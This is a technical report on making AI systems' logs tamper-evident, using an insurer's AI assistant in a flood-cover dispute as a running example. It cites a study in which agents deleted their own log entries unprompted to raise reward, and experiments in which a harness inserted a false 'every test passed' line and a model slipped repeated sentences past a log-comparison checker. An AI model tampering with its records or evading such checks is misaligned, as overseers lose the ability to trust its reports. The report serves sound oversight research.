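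A writer can show that an entry is no older than a certain time by including a value that nobody could have predicted before then. Bayer and colleagues state this as a general principle, and today the hash of the latest Bitcoin block would work. If an entry contains the hash of a block from 14:00 and has a timestamp from 17:00, someone assembled it between those times, give or take the error in Bitcoin's clock. This would expose an employee who filled in next week's records of human review in advance.

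The unpredictable value doesn't prevent backdating, because anyone in September can look up a block hash from March. It also dates only the entry, not the answer inside it, since software could copy an old answer into a new entry. Haber and Stornetta propose making timestamping part of the event itself, as in a telephone switch that needs a value from the previous call before it can handle the next one. Similarly, an AI assistant could need the previous entry's hash before it answered the next question, although the insurer would still control the software that enforced this rule.

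None of this shows that the customer received the recorded answer. The insurer's software could record "not covered", get a timestamp a second later and display "covered". Evidence of delivery has to come from the customer's side, for example from an app that stores the answer it displayed and gets its own timestamp for it.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between when an entry is written and the next anchor. Suppose the customer asks about flood damage at 10:15 on 3 March, and the insurer anchors a checkpoint every midnight. For the next 13 hours and 45 minutes, anyone who controls the log can change the answer and rebuild the chain. The midnight anchor would then commit to the false version, and the log would pass every later check. If nobody changes the entry before midnight, any later change will produce a hash that doesn't match the anchor.

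A daily anchor is enough to guard against an insurer whose motive to tamper arises in September, but it is too slow to stop an engineer who notices at 11:00 that a new instruction is producing wrong answers and wants to hide the mistake. An agent that can edit its own log might hide a mistake within seconds. The interval between anchors should therefore be shorter than the time someone would take to find a reason to tamper.

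Anchoring more often costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events from their Flight Recorder on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper secondary chain that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

| Events per anchor | Exposure window at one event per second | Number of anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
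| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Ethereum charges for transactions in units called gas, and 100 anchors on a test network used an average of 91,800 units each. To estimate the cost, Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed a gas price on each chain and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, so the real cost would rise and fall with both prices.

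At those prices, each anchor costs $6.89 on Ethereum and about a fifth of a cent on the secondary chain. One anchor a day would cost about $2,500 a year on Ethereum and less than a dollar on the secondary chain. The cost doesn't depend on the number of log entries, since each anchor contains only a hash.

An operator can also widen the window by anchoring late. Bindschaedler and colleagues say an outside party would have to watch whether the anchors arrive on schedule. Many secondary chains depend on a single server to put transactions in order. If that server fails, the window grows until the operator can anchor again, but earlier anchors remain valid.

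### Does a blockchain remove the need for prior agreement?

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the methods they compared, only a public blockchain works between parties who have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. They write that both sides must accept a timestamp authority to use one. Anyone can read a public blockchain, and an anchor survives even if the operator goes out of business.

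Their own caveats weaken the claim. The customer's lawyer has to know which contract (a program on the blockchain) holds the insurer's anchors and which account may write to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator publish both, for example in a signed document. If the insurer had never published them, it could anchor two versions of its log through two contracts and cite whichever suited it in September. If it had published them, two conflicting anchors for the same batch would count against it, and the earlier one would be treated as valid.

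The blockchain also stores only the hash, so someone has to keep the entry and the proof that connects it to the anchor, and the insurer has to be willing or obliged to hand them over. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that this needs a separate arrangement between the operator and its counterparties or regulator. That arrangement is also a prior agreement, which a customer who opens a chat window is unlikely to have.

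The experiments compared the full system only with versions that had no outside anchor, and the paper leaves a comparison with timestamp authorities to future work. It acknowledges that an authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

The blockchain has an advantage over a single authority because no one company can backdate an anchor. Tokens from two unrelated authorities, or a hash in a newspaper, provide some of the same protection. In the flood dispute, the choice of timestamp matters less than that the insurer anchored its log somewhere outside its control in March and that the customer can get the entry and its proof. How much weight a court gives each kind of timestamp depends partly on the law.

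### How signatures age

A timestamp authority's token is reliable only if its signature can't be forged. An RSA signature, for example, can be forged once someone factors the large number in the public key. Researchers track progress in factoring with published challenge numbers, and in 2020 a team factored one of 829 bits.

Cryptographers have long advised against 1,024-bit keys for this reason. Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits and are far harder to break with the same method. But if an authority signed tokens with a 1,024-bit key in 2005, anyone who breaks that key can forge tokens dated 2005.

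The weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 may be more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are in the mathematics underlying some widely used cryptography and have always existed. They have not named the affected methods, and they are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

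*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several outsiders' guesses about the missing details. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says he was briefed, told people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Valsorda suspects it is about 256-bit elliptic curves and thinks RSA might be safe for a while. Neither company has confirmed either view.

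There is also some doubt about the post-quantum methods. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system relied on. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic has since found a weakness in the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard. Anthropic says the attack does not break ML-DSA in practice, but that the company is "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run.

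Some methods for dating a log depend on signatures more than others. Anyone who could forge an authority's signature could create tokens for any date. Haber and Stornetta point out that linked timestamps keep their order without signatures, because the links are hashes. A hash printed in a newspaper doesn't need a signature either. On Bitcoin, a forger might spend other people's money or post new anchors in the insurer's name, but could not change an old block without redoing the computing work. Ethereum is more vulnerable to forgery, because computers approve its blocks by signing them.

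All of the methods depend on the hash function. Haber and Stornetta's argument implies that if someone broke SHA-256, every timestamp that relied on it would come into question, including the old ones. A forger would still need a second text that had the same hash and read like a genuine log entry. A strict format with no room for meaningless filler makes such a text harder to find.

### Renewing a timestamp

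A timestamp can remain valid after its signature method is broken if someone renews it before then. Suppose the insurer got an RSA token for the flood entry in March 2026. In 2028 it sends the entry and the old token together to an authority that uses a newer signature method, and gets a second token. In 2035 someone learns to forge the first authority's signatures. The second token shows that the first already existed in 2028, when only the first authority could have made it, so the March 2026 date is still reliable.

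In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing a certificate by timestamping it alone. But the certificate contains only the document's hash, so if someone later found another text with the same hash, the renewed certificate would fit both texts. A year later, they and Bayer corrected this mistake by timestamping the document and the certificate together.

RFC 4998, a 2007 internet standard for preserving evidence over long periods, distinguishes two cases. If only the signature method is weakening, the operator gets a new timestamp that covers the old one. If the hash function is weakening, the operator has to hash all the original data again with a stronger function and timestamp the result together with the earlier timestamps. A Merkle tree can cover many records at once, so an insurer could renew a year of entries with one new timestamp.

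Renewing the hash requires the original entries, so an insurer that kept only the hashes of its answers could renew the signatures but not the hashes. Adams and colleagues add that the operator should keep the old lists of revoked certificates, because anyone checking later needs to know whether the authority's key was still valid at the time.

Operators have to renew tokens before the old method fails, and they may not know when that is. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they had found before they told the public, and someone else could have found the same ones earlier. A token forged before the announcement would look genuine, and renewal would preserve it along with the real ones. An operator whose tokens rely on RSA or elliptic curves therefore has little reason to wait to renew them.

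Post-quantum signatures are larger. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. This would be a burden for a log that signs every entry, since the Flight Recorder uses only 512 bytes for a whole event, but not for a log that signs a checkpoint every hundred entries. An operator worried about the mathematics behind ML-DSA could sign its checkpoints with SLH-DSA, another post-quantum standard. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, but their security depends on hash functions, which the log already relies on.

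## What can AI logs learn from the public logs of web certificates?

An insurer that anchors its log could still anchor two versions and show them to different audiences. Website security had a similar problem, because the companies that vouch for websites could secretly issue false certificates. Google engineers responded with certificate transparency, a system of public logs that dates from 2013 and now protects billions of certificates (Zhang, *Right to History*). More than a decade of use has shown the strengths and weaknesses of such logs.

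### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to google.com, it must check that the server belongs to Google. The server presents a certificate, a small file that links the name google.com to a public key. A certificate authority, a company that is supposed to check who controls a website's name, signs the certificate. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities to trust. Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website, so one careless or hacked authority puts every site at risk.

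Those lists included DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed how an intruder entered its outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issue certificates on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's staff noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates they could find, and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the break-in. They had missed one for Google's sites, which someone used for weeks to pose as Google to about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

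According to Prins (2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*), DigiNotar's own records did not contain that certificate. The certificate was discovered because Chrome warned a user in Iran, who posted about it on a Google forum.

DigiNotar kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering and concluded that a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. Better evidence came from the requests that victims' browsers had sent to DigiNotar to check whether a certificate was still valid. A request about a serial number that DigiNotar didn't recognise could point to another false certificate. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not say whether there were more.

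### How certificate transparency works

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, a specification known as RFC 6962, proposed that authorities publish every certificate in logs that anyone can read. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they let Google find out that someone has issued one in its name. The process has six steps:

1. The authority signs a draft of the certificate and submits it to several logs. The draft contains a marker that makes browsers reject it, but issuing a false draft counts as issuing a false certificate.
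2. Each log server immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate.
4. Before the deadline, each log server adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and signs the new top hash. The specification calls the result a signed tree head, which is a kind of checkpoint.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, download the new entries, check that the log still contains all the old ones, and search for names they care about.
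6. The browser checks the promises and refuses to connect if they are missing.

A certificate log accepts only certificates that trace back to a known authority. This keeps out spam and makes it possible to tell who is responsible for a false certificate.

Authorities have a reason to take part because a certificate that isn't logged won't work in the browser. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days, and from three if it lasts longer, and at least two different organisations must run those logs. An authority that skips the logs doesn't break any rule in this policy, but Chrome will refuse its certificate. According to DigiCert, a large authority, Chrome introduced the requirement in January 2015 for the certificates that involve the strictest identity checks, and extended it to the others in April 2018.

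RFC 9162 formally replaced the 2013 specification in 2021, but log operators have mostly improved the older design in a different way. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that also runs logs, gave up its original logs. They cost nearly a million dollars a year to run, and six months of entries took up 7 to 10 terabytes. Several important logs run by various organisations had also missed the 24-hour deadline, which can lead browsers to stop trusting a log.

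Let's Encrypt's new logs follow a design that Valsorda suggested in 2023. The server adds each certificate to the log before it replies, rather than promising to add it later and possibly failing to. It also publishes the log as fixed files that are cheap to store and copy, while the older design needed a large database to answer each request.

AI services also have to choose between replying first and recording first. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a policy and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached the disk. Waiting for the disk cut the prototype's capacity from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240, and raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. A customer who asks about flood damage wouldn't notice 16 milliseconds, but a large service would need many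 such machines or have to write records in batches.

### When someone looks, and when nobody does

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the public logs, and Somogyi and Eijdenberg reported it four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015). Symantec said the certificate came from an internal test. It was valid for only one day, but Google still updated Chrome to block its key. Symantec dismissed several employees, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs*.

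Ten years later, the logs held similar evidence that nobody acted on for a year and a half. The internet company Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the network addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve certificates, all in the public logs, that Fina, a Croatian authority, issued for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

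Someone pointed out the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its bug-reporting programme. They responded only after Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, described the certificates on a public mailing list. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve, some within minutes of issuing them, but three were still valid.

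Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, so few companies were better placed to notice. It gives three reasons for the failure:

- Its alert system did not cover certificates for numeric addresses.
- It manages so many names that its staff could not review every new certificate by hand, and it had not built good enough filters.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its own names.

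Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. To misuse them, an attacker would also have had to intercept traffic from users whose software trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Android, and Apple and Mozilla products did not.

Cloudflare notified Microsoft at 12:16 on 3 September, and by 21:27 Microsoft was blocking the certificates. Finding the certificates took longer, and the owner of a name is not required to search the logs for it.

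Cloudflare also calls the detection "a lucky one". Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 accept unlogged certificates, so these certificates would still have worked if Fina had not logged them. Since June 2026, Chrome has required authorities to log all their public certificates, including those not meant for browsers. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) says that Chrome may stop trusting authorities that break its rules. But this threat works only against authorities that Chrome trusts, and Chrome did not trust Fina.

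The two cases suggest that a public log works when someone checks it and someone can reject anything missing from it. Rejecting unlogged certificates can stop a false one from working and makes authorities submit their certificates to the logs.

### Split views and witnesses

Looking at a log helps only if everyone sees the same log. An organisation that runs a log and is helping an attacker could show Google a tree without the false google.com certificate and show the victim's browser a tree that contains it. This is called a split view. As with a forked log, each version, checked alone, would pass every check.

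Laurie and colleagues proposed to catch this through gossip, in which a log's users compare signed tree heads with one another. Two conflicting tree heads signed by the same log would prove to anyone that the log's operator had cheated. They left the method for a separate document, which the IETF never finished, and browser makers hardly deployed gossip. Privacy was one difficulty, because a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which website its user is visiting. Chrome reduces the risk in another way by requiring promises from two organisations, since an attacker would have to corrupt both.

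The 2013 specification described the logs as "untrusted", but in the 2021 version Laurie and colleagues wrote that each log had to be treated as a trusted third party, because a dishonest log could evade the checks by showing different versions of itself to different people.

Independent witnesses are the newer defence. They sign a log's checkpoints as well as storing them, so they also help users who don't think to ask them. Under a specification called *tlog witness*, the log's server sends each new checkpoint to several witnesses with a consistency proof. Each witness checks that the new checkpoint is consistent with the last one it accepted from that log and, if so, adds its signature and the time. A user can then check an entry, the checkpoint and the witnesses' signatures offline.

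The protection depends on how many signatures the user requires. If there are n witnesses and the user requires k signatures, two conflicting checkpoints need 2k signatures between them. At least 2k − n witnesses must then have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. With five witnesses, the numbers are:

| Signatures required | Witnesses that must cheat to create a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
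|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

With five witnesses, requiring only two signatures gives no protection against conflicting versions of the log, because two honest witnesses could sign one version while two others sign another. Requiring all five signatures gives the most protection, but then a single broken machine would hold up the log.

Witnesses are still mostly at the testing stage. In spring 2026, a Google team was running test witnesses and preparing one for regular use, according to transparency.dev, a website for open-source logging projects. *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes the witness run by Geomys, a group of open-source software maintainers, as a test instance that is likely to have bugs. IPng Networks promises in *Certificate Transparency* to support one of its test witnesses until December 2029. It also lists a post-quantum key for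 that witness beside the Ed25519 one, which would help if Ed25519 proves weak.

transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* describes ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device that volunteers around the world can plug in, so that more people run witnesses. Because checkpoints and witnessing have shared specifications, logs of other things can use the same witnesses, according to transparency.dev. An AI operator could therefore ask outside witnesses for signatures now, although it would be relying largely on test services.

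The AI logging systems that borrow the certificate design mostly lack a way to check that everyone sees the same log. Beshane acknowledges that the prototype has no gossip or witnesses, so whoever holds its signing key could show different people different versions of the log. Zhang's agent log uses the same tree as certificate transparency and can export its top hash, but it doesn't yet compare that hash with anyone else's.

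### What carries over to AI answers

Witnesses would help in the flood dispute. The insurer could put every answer into a Merkle tree and send one checkpoint an hour to five witnesses, who would see only hashes. If the customer's lawyer required signatures from four of them, the insurer would need the help of at least three dishonest witnesses to produce a different log in September.

As with timestamps, the insurer could still record both "covered" and "not covered" in March and later show only the one it preferred, because a single, consistent log can contain both. In certificate transparency, monitors can read every entry, so they would find the extra one. Outsiders can't read a log of customers' conversations, so witnesses would confirm that past entries never changed but wouldn't notice that two of them conflict.

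Encryption could make a public log of private records possible. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) presents Sello, a system for AI agents that use outside services. Each service an agent uses signs a record of the agent's request, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log with witnesses. The owner then searches the log for the agent's records and decrypts them. This resembles a domain owner checking certificate logs for their own domain name, except that the agent's owner can read only their own entries.

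Encrypted records in a public log are hard to withdraw if the encryption is later broken. Sello encrypts with X25519, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda's suspicion about such curves is right, anyone who had copied the log might be able to read the old records. The records contain hashes of what the agent sent and received rather than the content itself, but they would still reveal which kinds of actions it took and when.

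Volume would also be a problem. If a large chat service answered a billion questions a day and logged 512 bytes for each, as the Flight Recorder does, its log would grow by about half a terabyte a day. That would fill one of Let's Encrypt's six-month logs in two to three weeks. The service could avoid this by publishing only checkpoints, but then outsiders would have no entries to monitor.

Few people would check a log of AI answers, even if they could read it. Google can recognise a false certificate in a public log because it knows which ones it has requested. But if an insurer's assistant tells a customer that a loss is covered and the log records "not covered", the entry looks like any other, and only the customer knows it is wrong. The customer has no reason to check when the answer is given. An app could automatically compare each displayed answer with the logged one, but the insurer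 usually supplies the app.

AI users also have no equivalent of the browser to refuse unlogged answers. A customer asking about flood cover is unlikely to reject a reply because it lacks signatures from witnesses. An organisation that buys AI services for thousands of people could require these signatures in its contract, and its software could reject answers without proof of logging. When an AI agent uses an outside service, that service could refuse requests that come without a way to record them. But Figuera admits that services currently have no reason to issue such records. Certificate authorities likewise had little reason to use public logs until browsers required it.

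### Public logs for AI software and model files

Public logs are a better fit for the software and model files that AI systems run on. There are far fewer model releases than model answers, and many users receive the same file. If the developer publishes the model openly, the file's hash reveals nothing private. The developer can watch the log for releases it didn't make, and a user's software can refuse a file that isn't in the log.

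The model file needs protection because it often passes through other companies. A hosting site could replace it with a version that contains a hidden fault, or a cloud company could tamper with the data during training. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes several tools for detecting such changes. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project lets developers sign model files, so that users can check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it. Sigstore, a system for signing software, issues signing credentials and relies on a public log. If someone signs a false model in a developer's name, the developer can find the record if it monitors the log.

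A signature doesn't show how the developer made the model. Atlas records each step, from preparing data to training and testing, and uses special hardware to verify the machines that did the work. A separate service keeps these records, and a checker compares them with what the developer said would happen. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on the further training of two existing language models. They assume that the service keeping the records is honest, an assumption that witnesses are meant to make unnecessary.

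Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, applies the idea to AI systems while they are running. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes a hash, called a measurement, of each version of the servers' software in a public log, and makes the software itself available to outside researchers. Before sending a request, the device gets an attestation from the server, a statement signed by the server's hardware about what software it is running. If that software's measurement isn't in the log, the device doesn't send the request.

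In Apple's design, outside researchers can examine the published software, and phones refuse to send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. The weakness is that Apple runs the log, designs the servers and writes the phone software that makes this check, so users depend on Apple to enforce it.

Apple's design logs the software but not the answers. Its servers are supposed to delete the user's data once they have replied, so they would have no record of an answer to produce in a dispute. If the insurer's assistant ran on such a system, the customer could have good evidence about the software that handled the question, but none from the server about the answer.

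An insurer could log its AI assistant's answers privately and publish a hash of each version of the assistant's instructions in a public log. There might be only a few dozen versions a year. If a new version on 1 March caused wrong answers, the insurer could not later replace it with a more careful one without contradicting the public log. But the hash would not show which version the assistant used in any particular conversation.

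SCITT, the IETF's design for registering signed statements, aims to give such logs a common form. A developer signs a statement about a file, for example that a certain hash belongs to version 4 of its model. A registration service checks the statement against its own rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement. The developer can send the statement and receipt with the file, and users can check both without contacting the service. The receipt shows only that the service registered the statement, not that the statement is true.

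The IETF group behind SCITT has focused on software and other supply chains. According to Figuera, none of the group's own drafts covered the actions of AI agents as of May 2026. Toraman's proposal to use SCITT for agents is an individual submission. SCITT needs less adaptation to register a model file, because it already handles signed statements about software.

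## How can anyone tell that something was left out of the log?

Anchors and witnesses can show that nobody has changed a log since March, but they cover only the entries in the log. Deleting a stored entry breaks a link in the chain. But if the insurer's software never stored the conversation of 3 March, the entry after that conversation would link to the entry before it, and the chain would pass every check.

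Entries can be missing from a log because a crash destroyed them before they reached the disk, the logging software skips some events by design, the operator left them out on purpose, or an agent deleted them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked, and also unprompted when doing so raised their reward.

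### What agent software records

Dai and colleagues examined 16 programs that run AI agents, mostly for writing software, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three only ever added to their logs, but an outsider would still have to trust the program about what the logs contained. The verdicts came from an AI model that read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each one. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no program that qualified. The sample leaves out programs whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

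Adding a hash chain would not have been enough. The researchers tested one with a sabotaged harness, the coding tool Aider. In 14 runs, Aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, lost data without any interference. It accepts one tool call (a request to run a command or use another tool) per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5. The model made 412 tool calls in those 28 runs, and 37 of them, or 9%, were missing from the saved records:

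- 21 had arrived together with other calls.
- 14 contained a setting that SWE-agent does not accept.
- 2 had no known explanation.

SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it rejected, so the gaps mostly hide actions the model attempted but never completed. Those attempts still matter to an investigator who wants to know what an agent tried to do before it caused damage. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, and nothing inside a record showed whether it was one of them.

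### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues also gave records to three AI models and a group of human volunteers. In 74% to 91% of cases, the models identified what had gone wrong in a run, but they were much worse at judging whether the record itself was reliable. To test this, the researchers removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each of 115 records, then asked the readers to pick out the altered ones.

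| Reader | Altered records identified | Genuine records wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Humans (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five genuine records. Omissions were particularly hard to detect. When Aider had left out a reply, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records as unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek did worse, flagging more of the faithful records than of the incomplete ones.

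Stronger models now exist and may be better at noticing clumsy edits. But if the harness leaves out an event cleanly, the record can be identical to that of a run in which the event never happened, so no reader could tell the two apart.

### Two histories, one log

Zhao and colleagues turned this observation into a proof. Suppose the insurer tells a regulator that its assistant didn't tell any customer in March that flood damage was covered. The log for March contains 10,000 answers, and that statement isn't in any of them.

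At least two histories fit this log. In the first, the assistant gave 10,000 answers and the claim is true. In the second, it gave 10,001, the answer of 3 March is missing from the log, and the claim is false. Anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a method that never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable".

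Zhao and colleagues prove that if someone could add a violation of a claim to any possible history without changing the independent records, no reliable method can ever find that claim supported. Signing the log or giving an outsider its checkpoints doesn't help, because an omitted action changes neither the entries nor the checkpoints.

Disproving a claim is easier than proving it. If one entry in the insurer's log reads "covered", the claim is false, however many other entries are missing. But some violations consist of a missing step, such as an agent sending an email that nobody approved. Proving one of these requires a complete record of approvals, since the approval might be in the missing part. A log that only the insurer writes can therefore be evidence against the insurer, but it can't prove that the insurer followed its own rules.

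### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but doesn't record actions that never happened. It also assumes that independent record-keepers keep accurate records that the audited party can't change.

A self-written log can't support a claim if the insurer could have left things out. If the insurer could also invent entries, even more histories would fit the same log. The assumption that no entries are invented matters when the log is used to contradict a claim. Software doesn't always meet this assumption, as Aider added a false sentence in half of the sabotaged runs. The assumption is still reasonable for the insurer, which has little motive to invent an answer that obliges it to pay, but less so if an angry employee can write to the log.

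Zhao and colleagues also count a separate team in the same company, such as the one that runs the mail server, as independent. An auditor checking an agent for the company's management can probably accept that, but a customer in a dispute with the company can't, because the same management directs both teams.

The proof also rules out only methods that are never wrong, and a court can decide that one history is more likely than another without such a method. If the insurer anchored its log every hour in March and had no reason then to hide the answer, the log is some evidence of what the assistant said, although it can't exclude the other history.

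### A second writer

A second writer is a party that neither the operator nor the harness controls, and it keeps its own record of the same events. Comparing the two records can reveal an omission that neither shows alone.

Dai and colleagues kept a second record of what coding agents do, in a ledger that the agent's harness could not write to. A harness has to call a model, and it has to start programs or change files to get anything done, so the ledger recorded every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. An event in the ledger but not in the harness's own record was omitted, and one in the harness's record but not in the ledger was invented or rewritten.

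The comparison exposed all 28 of Aider's falsified runs. In a larger test on five kinds of record, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 genuine records. Most of these false alarms came from the last output of a run, which the harness stores but never sends back to the model. After reading the records, the researchers added exceptions for such cases, which cut the false alarms to one.

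Because the researchers had adjusted the rules after seeing the data, they ran a stricter test, setting the rules before they recorded 84 new runs with a different model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and gave no false alarms on the 84 genuine records. Two more harnesses, tested later under the same rules, brought the totals to 116 of 122 alterations and no false alarms on 140 genuine records. The researchers also compared 199 genuine records with the ledger of a different task, and every record failed, so the rules were not simply too lenient.

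They also tried to defeat the comparison by giving an AI model the rules and asking it to slip a false entry into a record undetected. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. A one-line change to the rules then stopped all 50 further attempts, but it also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

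In another experiment, the harness changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The ledger of model messages therefore contained the false result. The ledger of programs stored the exit code that each program returned to signal success or failure, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The study has several limits:

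- It covered 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, with five harnesses and one operator.
- The ledger holds little about the last tool output of a run. It has the program's success code but not its text, and one of the two missed alterations was of this kind.
- The comparison does not check the prompts that the harness writes.
- The researchers ran the ledger themselves and assumed that the operator was honest.

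The last point matters most for the flood dispute. The customer there needs protection from the operator, but this ledger protects an operator from its own harness. It also sits between the harness and the model, while the disputed answer appeared on the customer's screen.

### A gateway that every action must pass

An operator can get a second record of an agent's actions by sending them all through a gateway, a separate server that logs them and passes them on. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for any action with serious consequences. In their example, a mail server delivered more emails than the agent's log contained.

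A gateway is useful only if nothing can bypass it. Dai and colleagues enforced this by blocking every network connection from each run except the one to the logging server. No other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs, and the restriction caused no model calls to fail. However, a company's agent may need to reach dozens of outside services, and someone has to block every other route and keep it blocked. Zhao and colleagues list "no action bypassed every recorded path" among the claims that no evidence can settle.

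A gateway also creates another copy of the data to store and protect. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed slightly more space than the records it checked, but in practice it took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second record keep only the fields needed to check a claim.

### Refusing to act until the entry is stored

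Developers can also build software that can't act without leaving an entry. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. It stores each decision in a hash chain before it answers the agent. If it can't store the decision, it returns an error instead. The operator chooses in advance whether the agent then stops or goes ahead and notes that it had no permission.

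Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure, such as crashing the database, cutting the network and filling the disk. Over 70 runs, including five without any failure, the agents' side sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. The log contained each of those decisions exactly once.

Shaw then checked that the test could detect a loss by setting the same database to report entries as saved slightly before they reached the disk. With that setting, the database lost seven decisions in five crashes, all of which the system had already sent out. The hash chains still verified because only their newest entries were missing.

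Instead of leaving actions out, the design can record decisions about actions that never happened. In 287 cases the system recorded a decision but its answer never arrived, and 4,548 answers came too late for the agent's software to use. An entry reading "allowed" therefore shows that the system made that decision, but doesn't prove that the agent acted on it.

The safeguard slows the service. Storing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer organisation could get about 58 decisions per second before delays became noticeable. Adding machines doesn't help much, because the entries in one chain have to be written in order. Beshane's prototype has the same limit when it waits for the disk. Raising the number of parallel workers from one to eight left the rate unchanged and increased the wait per request from 4 to 32 milliseconds. Separate chains do help, and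 Shaw's system handled about three times as many decisions with four organisations on four chains. However, someone has to check that none of the chains has disappeared, which takes more work as chains are added.

The other drawback is that the service stops when its log stops. During most of the failures that Shaw caused, the system refused nearly every request. Operators may not accept that, and the product's default setting lets an agent carry on without a recorded decision.

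Shaw designed both the system and the test, and ran the test on one laptop. Shaw also assumed that the operator is honest and that every action goes through the system. Storing first would stop a crash from erasing the insurer's answer of 3 March, but it would not stop the insurer from storing a different answer.

### Sequence numbers

If every conversation has a number and the log must contain every number, a missing conversation leaves a gap. Beshane's prototype opens a log only if its numbers run from zero without a break, and if it fails to write an entry, it stops instead of skipping to the next number.

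The numbers help only if each conversation is numbered before its entry can go missing. If the insurer's software assigns the number when it stores the entry, a conversation it never stores leaves no gap. The insurer could also close any gaps by renumbering the whole log while rebuilding the chain.

Renumbering the log would be much harder if customers had the numbers too. If the assistant displays "conversation 4,812" on 3 March, the customer can later ask for entry 4,812. The insurer then has to produce the conversation, admit that it is missing, or produce another customer's conversation, and that customer may remember a different number. Displaying the numbers costs the insurer almost nothing, but it lets anyone who starts two conversations a month apart estimate how many customers the insurer deals with.

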